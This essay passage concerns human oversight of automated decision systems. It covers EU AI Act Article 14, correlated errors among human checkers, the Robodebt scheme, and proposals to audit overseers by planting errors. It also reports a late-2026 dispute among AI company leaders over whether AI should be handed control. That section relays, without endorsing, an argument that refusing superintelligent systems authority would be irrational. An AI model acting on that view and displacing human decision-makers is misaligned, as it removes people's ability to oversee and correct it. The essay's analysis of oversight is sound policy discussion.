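For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Suppose each checker misses 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will miss 16% of them. If the second checker misses 80% of the false matches that the first one missed, perhaps because the two faces look alike, both will miss 32%. The second checker helps in either case, but helps much more if one of the two also finds out where the suspect was that day than if both only look at the same two photographs.

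Most important, an overseer who can only correct individual cases can't correct a bad method. The Australian tribunal had time, legal training and real power over each debt that came before it, but the scheme carried on for years. An official who overturns ten averaged debts in a week needs the power to suspend averaging, or a way to reach someone who has that power and doesn't depend on the savings.

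*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes a proposal along these lines by the researcher Ben Green, to replace oversight by individuals with oversight by institutions. An organisation would have to justify using a system, evaluate the system, and submit its plans for democratic review and approval. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have had to show that averaging gave correct debts before it sent the first notice. A review could still fail if the reviewers wanted the savings as much as the government did, but opponents would at least have had a chance to present the student's case in public.

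Individual overseers remain useful when they have enough time and their own evidence, such as a radiologist who knows about an operation that isn't in the program's data. The economist Johannes Walter says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about an AI system once someone is watching it. An organisation could guard against this by recording how often its overseers overrule the system and how those cases turn out. If they never overrule it, either the system is excellent or nobody is checking it properly. The organisation could find out which by planting a few errors and seeing whether the overseers catch them.

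### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should eventually let AI systems decide. Mills (2026) tied the dispute to Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, in a 25 November news report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company, Mills reported that some employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any person. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

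The employees reportedly argue that once AI systems can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to give them control would be irrational or even unethical, just as it would be to insist on human drivers when automated cars are safer.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against the idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who also works at OpenAI, told Mills that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them think it is good. Some may be predicting a handover without recommending it.

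Amodei replied on the day Axios published the report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. Raz's defenders can give essentially the same answer to the objection about expert dictators. Axios stood by its report.

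Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting an AI system complete a task from beginning to end. His examples of such tasks are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He thinks such automation is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives, but that it may make sense to slow or stop it where it threatens jobs or lets AI systems develop more powerful ones on their own.

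The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's reply didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject. Most of those remarks fit the distinction reasonably well. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well, which is close to the independence condition. A passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is harder to classify. It describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on a basis derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though Amodei presented this as one possibility and didn't recommend it.

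He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. The complaint has some merit, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. A promise to keep people in control means little until a company specifies which decisions people will still make. Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. She also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then lose control of those systems without anyone deciding to give it up.

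Amodei's distinction is clear enough for driving, where the passenger chooses the destination and a legislature sets the speed limit. It is less clear when completing a task means making choices about other people. Officials could have described Robodebt as the task of recovering overpaid benefits. To complete that task, someone had to decide whether the government or the recipient should prove what had been earned, how many years back to go, and whether to collect a debt that the recipient disputed. An AI system given the same task could make all those choices without anyone noticing. A legislature that wanted to make those choices itself would have to identify them before the system started work, and would need the power to stop the system afterwards.
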